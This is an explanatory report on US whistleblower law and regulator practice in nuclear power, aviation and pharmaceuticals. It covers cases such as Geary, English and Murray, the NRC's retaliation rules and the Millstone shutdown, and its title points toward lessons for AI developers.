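# Whistleblowing in nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals, and what it shows for AI developers

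## What does whistleblower protection consist of, and how do the three industries differ?

Whistleblowing means reporting danger or wrongdoing inside an organisation where one works or used to work, whether to a manager, a public authority or the press. Whistleblower protection is the law that limits what an employer may do to the person afterwards, together with the arrangements for receiving and acting on the report. The United States has no general whistleblower protection statute for private employers. Congress has instead legislated sector by sector. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists laws for nuclear energy in 1978, federal employees in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010.

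In nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals, a single failure can kill many people, and outsiders rarely see the weld, the flight software or the trial data in time to prevent it. A company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a nuclear plant, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to build an aircraft, and from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a drug, and each agency can withdraw that permission. Whistleblower protection nevertheless differs a good deal between the three industries, so we can ask how much it depends on having a dedicated regulator. The question matters for AI developers because they need no licence to build or release a model.

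### The default rule

Most American employees work "at will". Traditionally, this means that without a written contract for a definite term, the employer may end the job for good cause, bad cause or no cause, and the employee may leave just as freely (Muhl, 2001, *The employment-at-will doctrine*). Every state except Montana follows this rule, according to *Filling in the Gap* (Ali, 2026). Under this rule alone, a company could lawfully dismiss an engineer for reporting a cracked valve.

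George Geary had sold steel pipe for United States Steel for fourteen years when he came to believe that a new casing, designed for use under high pressure, had not been tested enough and endangered anyone who used it. He told his superiors, who ordered him to follow directions, but he kept objecting and went to a vice-president. The company re-evaluated the casing, withdrew it from the market, and dismissed Geary without notice in 1967. This is Geary's account, which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court had to accept as true because the company had asked for the case to be thrown out before trial. The court still ruled against him, four to three. Justice Pomeroy wrote for the majority in *Geary v. United States Steel Corp* (1974) that Geary had most likely "made a nuisance of himself" by going over his superiors' heads, and that a company may maintain internal order. Justice Roberts wrote in dissent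 that the company might well have fired Geary for keeping quiet, too.

Geary was a salesman with no claim to expertise. Pomeroy's opinion conceded that the power to dismiss is most open to abuse where an employee must exercise expert judgement about product safety, so an engineer might have done better. Courts in most states have since developed an exception for dismissals that offend "public policy"; Muhl counted 43 states that recognised it in October 2000. The exception helped an aircraft-parts inspector in California who said that his employer had dismissed him for complaining about shipments of defective parts. Justice Chin (1998) wrote the majority opinion of the state's highest court in his case, *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co*. FindLaw's *Employment Law Group Update* reports that the court reinstated his claim by five votes to two, on the ground that regulations, here federal aviation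 rules, can be a source of public policy. An inspector in a trade without such rules would have had a much weaker claim.

Elsewhere the exception protects less than the number of states recognising it suggests. Ali, who argues for widening it and chooses his cases to support that argument, describes a West Virginia cable technician who reported that colleagues were sabotaging communication lines to earn overtime. The technician alleged that someone had died in a medical emergency while the lines were down, and a state statute made the sabotage a crime. In 2023 the court still found no substantial public policy at stake, because it read the statute as protecting property. In Georgia, which does not recognise the exception, a psychiatric nurse told her managers that severe understaffing had made a patient's suicide attempt possible, and they fired her. Her claim under the state whistleblower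 statute failed because no Georgia law forbade understaffing.

Most state statutes cover a report only if the employee reasonably believes that the conduct is illegal, but plenty of dangerous conduct is legal. This is the most important gap for safety, and the nurse's case illustrates it. New York and Maine are unusual in covering more. New York's law also protects an employee who reasonably believes that a practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". In most other states, an engineer cannot know until her lawsuit ends whether a judge will find a public policy in her favour. If a statute has been written for her industry, she can look up beforehand which employers it binds, which reports it covers and what each side must prove.

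### Four separate things

Whistleblower protection has at least four parts, and a system can have some without the others.

Whistleblower protection can include four things. The first is a right not to suffer retaliation, which is dismissal, demotion, harassment or other harm for reporting a problem. The second is a channel for the report, such as a manager, a hotline or an inspector's office. The third is a duty on somebody to investigate the danger itself. The fourth, offered by a few laws, is a reward on top of compensation for the employee's losses.

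Geary had a channel, since the vice-president listened and somebody evidently looked into the casing, but he had no legal right to keep his job after using it. The opposite case, in which an employee wins her job back but the fault she reported isn't fixed, is at least as worrying for the public.

Under the False Claims Act, the US statute against defrauding the government, a private person (the relator) may sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Luskin attributes nearly $53 billion, about 70 per cent of what the United States recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, to whistleblower tips. That figure covers fraud of every kind and doesn't show how many lives the tips saved. The drug company Eli Lilly tried to have the statute's whistleblower provisions struck down as unconstitutional but lost its bid at the Supreme Court, as Serebrov (2026) reported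 in May in *Supreme Court upholds FCA's 'whistle while you work'*. The statute rewards only the exposure of false claims on public funds, so an employee who reports a dangerous drug earns nothing under it unless the maker has also cheated a government programme.

### What an employee has to prove

The right not to be punished depends on three terms, and the 2000 aviation statute known as AIR21 has a clear version of each. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, investigates retaliation complaints under AIR21 and more than twenty other statutes. Its investigators work from a short manual, the *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform* (2026).

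Protected activity means the acts for which a statute forbids retaliation. Under AIR21, it covers giving the employer or the federal government information about an actual or alleged violation of aviation safety law, starting a proceeding about one, and testifying or assisting in such a proceeding. The employee may be wrong about the violation, but she must actually believe in it, and a reasonable person with her training and experience must be able to believe it too. She does not have to name the rule, as long as her report is specific enough to investigate. The Department of Labor's review board has extended protection to refusals, such as a pilot's refusal to fly because he reasonably thinks the crew is too tired.

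An adverse action is anything that might dissuade a reasonable employee from such activity. Examples include dismissal, demotion and denial of overtime.

Under the contributing-factor test, the employee need only show that her report more likely than not played some part in the employer's action. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway. The law deliberately holds the employer to a much higher standard of proof than the employee, though one below the criminal standard.

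Until recently, it was unclear how much a whistleblower had to prove about her employer's motive. Trevor Murray, a research analyst at the bank UBS, lost his job after telling his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a corporate fraud statute that uses AIR21's test. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that an employee need not prove "retaliatory intent", meaning something like animus. An employer that dismisses someone because of a protected report breaks the law even if it bears no grudge.

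The case then went back to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in Manhattan. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss Murray. The appeals court ruled that a factor must "actually cause or help cause" the dismissal, and it threw out his award of $903,300 because of the instruction, Claims Journal (2025) reported. Murray asked the Supreme Court to restore the broader wording, which other appeals courts accept. UBS (2025) replied that the factor must have had "a share in bringing about" the result. The justices declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), so the test is now slightly harder to meet in New York than in much of the country. OSHA tells its investigators to look for a factor that "in any way affects the outcome", which leaves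 out the words "tends to".

### An invented case

Suppose an inspector works for a company that builds wing parts under an FAA certificate. On 3 March she emails her manager that colleagues are signing off bolts without the required torque check. On 14 April the company dismisses her for lateness. She has been late nine times since January. At common law she would probably have no claim, at least in a state that recognises no exception to at-will employment.

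Under AIR21 she has 90 days from the dismissal, until 13 July, to complain to OSHA. She has to show that her email was protected activity, that the company knew of it, that she suffered an adverse action, and that the email contributed to the dismissal. The email was protected if she reasonably believed that the missing checks broke a safety rule. The email itself proves that the company knew, and the dismissal letter proves the adverse action. The contested point is whether the email contributed to the dismissal. The six-week gap is evidence that it did, since OSHA counts close timing as a sign, along with hostility to the report, a change in how managers treated the employee, and harsher treatment than colleagues received. Her case is much stronger if nobody had mentioned her timekeeping before 3 March, or if two inspectors with worse records kept their jobs. She does not have to prove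 that the bolts were loose, that her manager was angry or that she was punctual.

The company must now prove that it would have dismissed her for the nine late arrivals even if she had made no report. Showing that they would justify dismissal is not enough. The U.S. Supreme Court described this as a comparison with an otherwise identical employee who had made no report. The company will probably win, even if the email also played a part, if it produces written warnings from January and February, a rule that the eighth late arrival means dismissal, and the files of three people it dismissed under that rule last year. It will probably lose if its first warning is dated 10 March and it has never before dismissed anyone for lateness. OSHA can then order it to take her back, pay her lost wages and damages, and cover her legal fees.

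The nuclear statute uses the same two-step test. A drug company employee who relies on the False Claims Act's retaliation clause has more to prove, because that clause does not use the test.

### What a licensing authority adds

In the inspector's case, OSHA's whistleblower investigators examine why she lost her job. OSHA was not required to find out whether anyone was checking the bolts. The investigators can repair the harm to her, and the threat of having to pay may deter other employers, but they cannot stop the production line or ground the aircraft that already carry the parts. They do send every AIR21 complaint, and their findings, to the FAA.

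The FAA can act on the parts because it controls certification. A manufacturer needs one certificate for an aircraft's design and another to produce copies of it, each aircraft needs one before it may fly, and an airline needs one to operate. The agency can demand an answer to a reported fault and withhold or withdraw any of these certificates until it gets one. The NRC has similar power over reactors, and the FDA over drugs. The NRC and the FAA can also fine a company for retaliation, in addition to whatever OSHA awards the employee. The NRC investigates retaliation itself, whereas the FAA largely leaves that to OSHA.

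Licensing also shapes the protection in two other ways. First, it helps determine who is protected. AIR21 binds holders of FAA certificates and their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, so an investigator begins by checking whether the employer belongs to one of these groups. Second, licensing produces the detailed rules that make a report legally recognisable. The inspector could reasonably believe there was a violation because a written torque requirement existed, while the Georgia nurse had no such rule to cite.

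The table sets the three arrangements side by side.

| | Nuclear power | Aviation | Pharmaceuticals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | NRC | FAA | FDA |
| Protection statute | Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act | AIR21 | None dedicated to drug safety; the False Claims Act covers reports of fraud |
| Who investigates retaliation | OSHA, for the employee's remedy; NRC, for penalties on the company | OSHA, though the FAA can fine the company | No agency under the False Claims Act; the employee sues |
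| Who investigates the danger | NRC | FAA | FDA; the Department of Justice pursues the fraud |
| Reward | No | No | Yes, a share of money recovered for the government |

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Nobody can compare these systems by counting the disasters each prevented. If a company fixes a valve after an engineer complains, there is usually no public record and no way to tell whether the valve would have failed. Geary's casing is known today only because his employer dismissed him and he sued. If the vice-president had thanked him and let him keep his job, his report would have been just as useful, but it would not appear in any court record. Even the lawsuit did not establish how dangerous the casing was.

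The cases that reach the public are therefore a selected sample, which can be badly misleading. Suppose a hundred engineers report faults, ninety get a quiet repair, ten suffer retaliation, and three of those ten sue. Someone who looked only at the lawsuits would conclude that reporting always leads to retaliation, when the true rate is one in ten. Public cases can just as easily understate the problem, because they leave out employees who settle privately, miss the 90-day limit, or stay silent after seeing what happened to a colleague. A fall in complaints at a plant may mean that its managers have improved or that its workers have given up on reporting.

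## How does the law protect nuclear workers who report safety concerns?

A nuclear worker who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), or both, as the NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns* explains. Under Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, the Department of Labor can order her employer to reinstate her and pay lost wages and damages. Under its own regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, the NRC can punish the employer, but it cannot get her job back or award her money.

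The NRC has its own process for handling retaliation because of the effect on everyone else at the plant. If a company dismisses an engineer over a report, her colleagues may decide to keep quiet about the next fault, and paying her compensation two years later may not change their minds. The NRC calls this a "chilling effect" and treats it as a safety problem, so it can act against the company whether or not the engineer wins anything.

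### How Congress and the courts built the worker's claim

Congress added the employee-protection section, Section 210, in 1978. In a 1984 notice, the NRC suggested that some of the complaints then reaching the Department of Labor arose because companies still did not know their duties under it.

The law's original text protected workers who started, testified in or helped with a proceeding under the nuclear statutes. It did not mention workers who only told their boss about a concern. This was a serious omission, because nuclear plants employ quality inspectors whose job is to report defects to their employer.

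The appeals courts disagreed about whether the law protected inspectors who reported defects only within their company. In *Brown & Root v. Donovan* (1984), a contractor at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas had dismissed an inspector who filed internal reports of defects. The Fifth Circuit ruled against him because he had not contacted any public authority. In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems* (1984), which concerned an inspector at a plant in Washington State, the Ninth Circuit held that internal reports were protected because the NRC's regulatory system relied on quality inspectors. The Tenth Circuit agreed in *Kansas Gas & Electric v. Brock* (1985). As a result, an inspector dismissed for reporting defects internally had a legal remedy in Kansas but not in Texas.

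Duke Power, a licensee, had argued that a worker had to contact the NRC to gain protection. The NRC sided with the inspectors, replying in a letter of June 1986 that reporting a problem to the employer was enough. The NRC's *Employee Protection from Employers for Revealing Safety Violations* summarises the letter.

Another dispute was whether the federal statute displaced state law. Vera English, a laboratory technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, complained to managers and the NRC that colleagues were not cleaning up radioactive spills. When nothing changed, she marked a contaminated patch on a work table with red tape and left it there. Days later the patch was still contaminated, and she showed it to her supervisor. The company charged her with knowingly failing to clean up contamination and later dismissed her.

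Vera English complained to the Department of Labor that General Electric had fired her from a nuclear fuel plant for reporting safety violations. An administrative law judge found that the company had broken the law, but the Secretary of Labor dismissed her complaint because she had missed the deadline, which was then only 30 days. She also sued under North Carolina law for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the federal law protecting nuclear whistleblowers did not block her suit. Nuclear workers can therefore bring a state claim in addition to a federal one, though how much that helps depends on the state.

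Congress rewrote the section in 1992 and renumbered it 211. The new text expressly protects a worker who notifies her employer of an alleged violation, which ended the split between the courts. It also protects a worker who refuses to do unlawful work, if she has told her employer what is unlawful about it. Congress extended the deadline for filing a complaint from 30 days to 180, adopted the contributing-factor test and confirmed that workers keep their rights under other laws. English filed her complaint a little over three months after the company's final notice, so it would have met the new deadline.

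The 1992 amendments also require the NRC to treat a safety hazard separately from the related employment dispute. The NRC may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because a related retaliation complaint is pending. If the Department of Labor finds no retaliation, the NRC may not treat that finding as evidence that there is no hazard.

The last large change, in 2005, lets a worker take her case to a federal district court if the Department of Labor has issued no final decision within a year and she is not to blame for the delay. The court then considers the case afresh. According to the summary that accompanies the U.S. Code's *Title 42, §5851*, either side has 60 days to appeal a final order, and courts may award legal fees.

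### What 10 CFR 50.7 says

The regulation applies to any company that holds an NRC licence or has applied for one, along with its contractors and subcontractors. Including contractors is important because outside firms do much of the building and repair work at nuclear plants. The rule also covers applicants, so it protects workers while a plant is still being planned or built, when faults are cheapest to fix. Similar regulations cover fuel, waste and other nuclear materials.

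*Employee protection* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, protects largely the same activities as the statute. It covers workers who give the NRC or their employer information about possible violations, refuse unlawful work, ask the NRC to take action, or testify before the NRC, before Congress or in other federal or state proceedings about the nuclear statutes. It also protects workers who are about to help with any of these activities, even if no formal proceeding follows.

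A worker may go to the NRC without telling her employer, although the agency prefers that she tell both. A 1995 draft of its policy said that workers who went to the NRC still had a duty to inform their employer, except in limited situations. Commenters objected that this would deter people who feared retaliation, and the agency deleted the sentence. The final version, *Policy Statement for Nuclear Employees Raising Safety Concerns Without Fear of Retaliation* (1996), says only that workers should normally have told their employer by the time they come to the NRC.

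The protection has two limits. It excludes a worker who deliberately causes a violation without direction from the employer, so a technician cannot sabotage a pump and then claim protection for reporting it. General Electric's accusation against English shows how an employer might try to use such an exclusion against someone trying to draw attention to a hazard. Also, as in aviation, a company may still dismiss a worker for legitimate reasons.

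The regulation also forbids any employment agreement, including a settlement of a retaliation complaint, that would stop or discourage a worker from engaging in protected activity, such as speaking to the NRC. Before the NRC adopted this rule, Joseph Macktal, an electrician at Comanche Peak, had settled his complaint against Brown & Root on terms that restricted his testimony about the plant. Without the ban, a company could pay a worker to stay silent about a safety problem as part of a settlement, and a worker with no income might well accept. The two sides may still keep other terms private, such as the sum paid.

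Finally, the company must display a notice, NRC Form 3, where workers will see it on the way to or from their workplace. The notice explains how to report a concern and how to complain of retaliation. The company must post it within 30 days after the NRC dockets the licence application and keep it up until 30 days after the licence ends. This is easy to do and useful, because workers have only 180 days to complain of retaliation, and the right is of little use to those who learn of it later.

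### What the NRC can do to companies and managers

The NRC can respond to retaliation by denying, suspending or revoking a licence, imposing a fine or taking other enforcement action. Shutting down a reactor over one dismissal would be extreme, so fines and formal notices of violation are the more realistic penalties.

The NRC's Enforcement Policy has long ranked violations in four severity levels, from I (most serious) to IV. In retaliation cases, the level has depended heavily on the rank of the manager responsible. The NRC has traditionally leaned toward level I for retaliation by senior corporate management, level II for plant or middle management, and level III for a first-line supervisor. The reasoning is that a vice-president's actions influence workers more than a foreman's.

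The NRC normally fines companies for violations at the top three severity levels. The Atomic Energy Act set the maximum fine at $100,000 per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $300,000. For a power reactor, the policy has started at the full amount for level I, 80 per cent for level II and 50 per cent for level III. The NRC can then increase the fine or reduce it to nothing, depending on the company's record, whether the company found the problem itself and what it did to fix it.

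These sums are small for a reactor's owner. A 1,000-megawatt unit selling electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour takes in $300,000 in seven and a half hours, so the fine alone probably deters few companies. A public finding of retaliation may worry them more, because it comes from the agency that inspects the plant and decides on its next licence amendment.

In its 1996 statement, the NRC says it will consider action against both a contractor that retaliates and the licensee that hired it. The agency looks at how closely the licensee supervised the contractor, whether the licensee could have prevented the retaliation, and how it responded to the complaint. This gives licensees a reason to monitor contractors' personnel decisions, which they might otherwise ignore.

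The agency also gives companies credit for resolving a case internally, and suggests that they might keep paying the worker while the dispute is open. The credit helps the worker get her money sooner. But a company that dismisses someone and then quickly compensates her may face a lighter penalty, even though her colleagues have already seen her dismissed.

A separate rule on deliberate misconduct, 10 CFR 50.5, applies to individual managers and other employees of licensees and contractors. It forbids them to intentionally do something that they know would put a licensee in breach of NRC rules, or that they know violates a company's own requirements or policies. Retaliation puts the licensee in breach of 50.7, so a manager who knowingly orders it can also break 50.5. The NRC can send him a notice of violation or bar him from licensed nuclear work for a period of years. For someone who has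 spent his whole career in nuclear power, a ban is a far heavier penalty than a fine is for his employer. But the NRC has to prove what he knew, so a manager who retaliates on impulse, without realising that the law forbids it, may go unpunished even if the company is fined.

### One complaint on both tracks

Suppose a technician works for a maintenance contractor at a nuclear plant. On 2 February she tells her supervisor that colleagues are signing off on pump tests they never did. On 2 March the contractor lays her off.

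The worker has until 29 August to complain to the Department of Labor. Under the 2011 text of 50.7, she would file with the department's Wage and Hour Division, but complaints now go to OSHA, which accepts them orally or in writing and in any language. She files on 1 June. The statute gives the department 30 days from then to investigate and 90 days, until 30 August, to issue an order, but cases often take much longer. Either side can object to OSHA's findings within 30 days and ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. If she still has no final decision by 1 June the following year, she can go to federal court.

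She also calls the NRC. Its technical staff can check whether anyone ran the pump tests. Its investigators can examine why she lost her job and need not wait for the Department of Labor, but they do not have to take the case. The 1996 statement says the NRC sets priorities according to a case's potential merits and its significance relative to other investigations. If the investigators find retaliation, the agency can act against the contractor, the plant's owner and the supervisor, and each can contest the penalty.

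The two agencies could easily reach different outcomes. If she had waited until September to complain, the Department of Labor would probably have dismissed her case as late, as it did English's. The NRC could still have fined the contractor, because the general federal time limit for such penalties is five years. If she settles in July for a year's pay, her claim ends, but the NRC's investigation can continue and she remains free to speak to its investigators.

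She could also win at the Department of Labor while the NRC does nothing. Suppose the contractor laid off forty people that week, and the evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that she would have been among them without her report. If she shows that the report played some part, she wins, because the contractor would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have laid her off anyway, and 60 per cent falls well short of that. Section 50.7 forbids action taken "because" of protected activity but does not place that burden on the employer. The NRC has to make its own case for a penalty, and on the same evidence it might reasonably decide not to seek one.

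If she loses on both tracks, the pumps may still be untested, and the NRC still has to deal with them.

### The rule revisions of 2026

The NRC is rewriting much of its rulebook because Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations. The NRC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* describes nearly all the resulting rules as deregulatory, but none of the proposed rules in it is about employee protection. Sections 50.5 and 50.7 were both still in force on 16 July 2026, according to *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

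On 30 March 2026, the NRC widened the protection by amending a companion rule, *Employee protection* in the Code of Federal Regulations, so that its ban on retaliation also covers activities protected under Part 53. Part 53 is a new set of reactor licensing rules with its own sections on employee protection and deliberate misconduct.

Other proposals are still open. The largest, dated 1 July 2026, would amend Part 50, which contains the employee protection rule, 50.7. Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026) lists the proposal's subjects as construction, siting, quality assurance, licence renewal, decommissioning funding and fuel enrichment. Employee protection is not on the list, but the proposal could still include a smaller change to it. The quality assurance changes could also affect whistleblowers, since fewer written requirements would leave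 fewer violations to report.

Section 211 gives the worker a claim against her employer, and only Congress can repeal it. The NRC's power to punish the employer under 50.7 is less secure, because the NRC can amend that rule through ordinary rule-making.

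## Can a regulator make a workplace safe to speak in?

The NRC can fine a company for retaliation only after it has happened. Since the 1990s, the agency has also tried to influence how plants treat employees before anyone loses a job. It wants every licensee to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", where employees can raise safety concerns with their managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation. This is hard to regulate because it depends on what employees believe. An inspector can check whether a company has posted a notice or dismissed an engineer, but cannot look up whether a welder thinks that complaining would get him fired.

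### The NRC reviews itself

In July 1993, while its Inspector General and a Senate subcommittee were examining its treatment of whistleblowers, the NRC set up a team to find out whether it was doing enough to protect them. The team consisted of NRC officials, led by the agency's director of enforcement. Its report, *Reassessment of the NRC's Program for Protecting Allegers Against Retaliation* (Lieberman, Greeves and colleagues, 1994), nevertheless concluded that the agency "has not taken sufficient steps within its authority" to let workers speak without fear.

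The NRC then oversaw more than 100 nuclear power plants and over 6,000 other users of nuclear material, and could examine only a small part of what they did. It depended on employees for the rest. It shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after employees reported inattentive operators, and an irradiation plant in New Jersey after employees reported bypassed safety interlocks. But an employee who suffered retaliation usually had to pay for a long lawsuit to get a remedy. Lieberman and colleagues worried that employees who knew this might keep quiet.

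They also described how retaliation can start without anyone intending it. A technician tells his supervisor about a faulty pump, they disagree about how serious it is, and the technician goes to a more senior manager. The supervisor feels that the technician has questioned his judgement. From then on, the technician may see any criticism as punishment, and the supervisor's irritation makes real punishment more likely. Colleagues who know only part of the story may conclude that reporting is dangerous, even if no retaliation has occurred. A regulator that acts only on proven retaliation will miss the early conflict and its effect on colleagues.

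People who had taken concerns to the NRC had complaints about the agency too. According to its own later summary (NRC, 1999), they feared that it would reveal their identities, heard little about the progress of their cases, and waited too long for an answer. They also objected to its practice of referring concerns back to the company for investigation, with good reason if they had gone to the NRC because they distrusted their managers.

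The team made 47 recommendations, including a survey to measure how free workers felt to speak, a maximum fine of $500,000 a day for each violation, and new criteria that would have added about 18 full investigations of retaliation a year. But the team thought regulation could have only a limited effect on the workplace itself. It believed the right attitude had to come from a company's managers, and it proposed a policy statement instead of a rule.

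### What the policy statement asks for

The resulting document, the NRC's *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996), asks managers to review concerns promptly, rank them by importance to safety, and tell the employee the outcome. It recommends training for supervisors, partly so that they don't treat someone who bypasses them as a "problem employee". If an employee alleges retaliation, senior managers should make sure someone at the right level reconsiders the disputed decision. If they still think it was justified, they may need to explain it to the employee's colleagues, as far as privacy allows.

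The statement also encourages companies to let workers raise concerns without going through their supervisor. Many large plants have an employee concerns programme, an office outside the chain of command where workers can report problems in confidence. The NRC thought such a programme needed to be easy to reach, independent, adequately funded and able to protect identities. Above all, it needed visible support from managers and the trust of employees. An office that passes every complaint to the supervisor concerned would probably do more harm than having none.

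Industry objected to much of the draft. Companies said its passages on concerns programmes and contractors were too prescriptive. They also said that the NRC was imposing new requirements without following rulemaking procedures, including its "backfit rule", which limits new requirements for existing plants. Some commenters doubted that concerns programmes helped at all.

The final text was weaker than the draft on several points. In the draft, the NRC (1995) wanted senior managers to become "directly involved" in investigating alleged retaliation. In the final version, they only had to ensure that somebody investigated it properly. The draft called it important for licensees to provide "safety nets" outside the chain of command, but the final version let each licensee decide whether it needed any. The NRC had also "expected" licensees to take steps to make contractors aware of their duties,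 but the final version said only that they "should consider" doing so.

The statement creates no new requirements. A company that ignores it breaks no rule until it retaliates against somebody, when the NRC can act under its existing regulation, 10 CFR 50.7.

### Millstone

While the NRC was drafting the statement, George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, was trying to get the agency to act on a concern about the company's three-reactor Millstone plant in Waterford, Connecticut. When a reactor shuts down for refuelling, workers move used fuel into a deep pool of water, which carries away the heat the fuel still gives off. In 1992 Galatis found that crews at Unit 1 were routinely moving the entire core into the pool, although the plant's safety analysis assumed that only about a third of the core would normally go in.

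The crews were also moving the fuel too early. Eric Pooley reported in *Time* magazine in March 1996 that they had sometimes started 65 hours after shutdown, although the plant was supposed to wait 250 hours. If the cooling system had failed with so much hot fuel in the pool, the water could have boiled. By Pooley's account, the shortcut saved about two weeks at each refuelling, and replacement power cost the company $500,000 a day. The company therefore saved roughly $7 million each time, which gave it a strong reason not to want the problem raised.

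Galatis pressed his managers to deal with it, then went to the NRC, and learned that NRC staff had known about the practice for years. In August 1995, he and a campaign group called We the People petitioned the agency to suspend Unit 1's licence. Meanwhile, the company applied for a licence amendment to permit full-core transfers, and the NRC granted it in November.

By then, Unit 1 had shut down for refuelling, and it never ran again. The NRC began to ask whether the Millstone reactors differed from their licences in other ways, and they did. Unit 2 shut down in February 1996 and Unit 3 in March, the month *Time* put Galatis on its cover. In June the NRC moved the plant into its lowest performance category, so no unit could restart without a vote by the commissioners who head the agency.

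An NRC review group found that managers at Millstone had been intolerant of dissent for years. The group also criticised the NRC, whose staff responded with plans for better training in handling allegations. These plans included a standard format for letters, so that a worker could see how the agency had understood her concern and why it had closed the case (NRC, 1997).

On 24 October 1996, the NRC ordered Northeast Utilities to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to hire an independent organisation, subject to NRC approval, to oversee it. The order went much further than the policy statement the NRC had issued five months earlier. The company chose Little Harbor Consultants, whose team worked at the plant and reported in public meetings.

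Little Harbor measured willingness to speak mainly through structured interviews with employees and contractors, which its staff repeated over time to compare the answers. Interviewers asked whether people would raise a concern, whom they would take it to, and how managers had handled earlier ones. Staff also examined the employee concerns programme's files and looked into alleged retaliation. Before restart, the company had to show that employees were willing to raise concerns, that line managers and the concerns programme dealt with them effectively, and that management could recognise and correct trouble in particular departments.

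The files and the retaliation cases mattered because interviews alone could mislead. Everyone at Millstone knew that the reactors, and therefore their jobs, depended on a favourable assessment, so even a worker who was still afraid had a reason to sound confident. A 1997 dispute over the dismissal of two contractors who had raised concerns was probably more revealing than many interviews. Afterwards, the company set up a board of senior managers to review proposed disciplinary action before it took effect.

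The NRC commissioners authorised the restart of Unit 3 in June 1998. By then, Northeast Utilities had satisfied Little Harbor and the NRC about the work environment, and a separate contractor had checked whether the reactor matched its licence. Little Harbor's oversight continued after the restart, and the NRC lifted the order in March 1999. Unit 2 restarted that spring. The company decided to close Unit 1 for good.

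Millstone is the best evidence that a regulator can change how a company treats people who raise concerns. However, the NRC had exceptional leverage there. Its $2.1 million fine equaled about two days' output from Unit 3 at $40 a megawatt-hour, while the company lost more than two years' output to the shutdown. Northeast Utilities also replaced much of its nuclear management during those years, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement was due to the overseer rather than the new managers.

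### Why the NRC never made it a rule

In February 1997 the NRC proposed to standardise what it was doing at Millstone. It listed signs that a work environment was deteriorating, such as findings of retaliation, or a rise in allegations to the NRC while fewer people used the company's own concerns programme. It also listed remedies it might order, including independent surveys, an oversight group and a "holding period". The holding period would have required companies to keep paying workers during a dispute, which the 1996 statement had only suggested.

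Nearly all of the 31 comments on the proposal opposed it. Callan (1997), in *Resolution of Public Comments in Response to Request for Public Comments*, reported that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had called it an "unjustified radical departure from existing policy". The institute said the indicators were subjective and the NRC had no power to impose a holding period. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, also opposed the plan, because it thought rigorous enforcement of the existing rules would be enough. A local branch of the electrical workers' union was one of the few supporters. The commissioners withdrew the proposal in January 1998.

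In 2002, after a task group had spent two years examining how the NRC handled retaliation, a team of senior managers revived the idea and recommended a binding rule on the work environment. Licensees would have had to run proper programmes, and the NRC would have inspected them. In exchange, the NRC would have left most individual retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor.

The managers wanted to move the agency's effort from individual disputes to the conditions that produced them. At a public briefing that December, transcribed by the NRC (2002), they said that policing workplaces through individual cases used a lot of the agency's resources. The process could take years when it overlapped with the Department of Labor's, and people on both sides found the NRC's investigators intimidating. Companies had complained of "dual regulation" by the two agencies. They wanted the NRC to leave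 all but the worst cases to the Department of Labor, but they did not want a new rule in return.

Lochbaum (2002), in *SECY-02-0166*, argued against the rule for the Union of Concerned Scientists at the same meeting. He complained that the managers had revived "a bad idea" from 1997 outside the public process, and that nobody had clearly defined a safety-conscious work environment. He wanted the NRC to investigate every retaliation claim that was plausible on its face, unless all parties agreed to mediation. If it confirmed a claim, he wanted it to punish the individuals responsible and, where appropriate, order the company to improve its safety culture. Under the managers' plan, the NRC might have inspected the company's training programme but left the case of a worker punished by her boss to another agency.

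The commissioners rejected the rule on 26 March 2003. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2003), the memorandum recording the decision, records subjectivity as a principal objection to regulating safety culture directly and directs the staff to watch for objective measures developed abroad. The objection is reasonable because a company facing a fine is entitled to know what it did wrong, and an impression that its employees seem nervous doesn't make that clear. But the NRC had already relied partly on such a subjective judgement to keep Millstone shut.

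The commissioners also allowed the staff to refer less serious retaliation complaints to the licensee if the whistleblower consented and the licensee had an adequate concerns programme. This gave licensees a reason to set one up. It also extended the practice of referring cases back to the employer, which whistleblowers had complained about in the 1994 review.

### The 2005 guidance

The commissioners asked for a guide to good practice instead of a rule. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) tells companies that the NRC expects such an environment "although not required by regulation". It is more practical than the 1996 statement, and recommends interviews with departing employees, who may feel more able to speak, and leniency towards people who report their own mistakes. It also suggests that senior managers review proposed dismissals,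 much as Millstone's board did. They should ask whether the employee has raised a concern, whether the company knows of it, and whether it is influencing the decision. They should also check for unusual haste and for conflicts with the employee's past appraisals.

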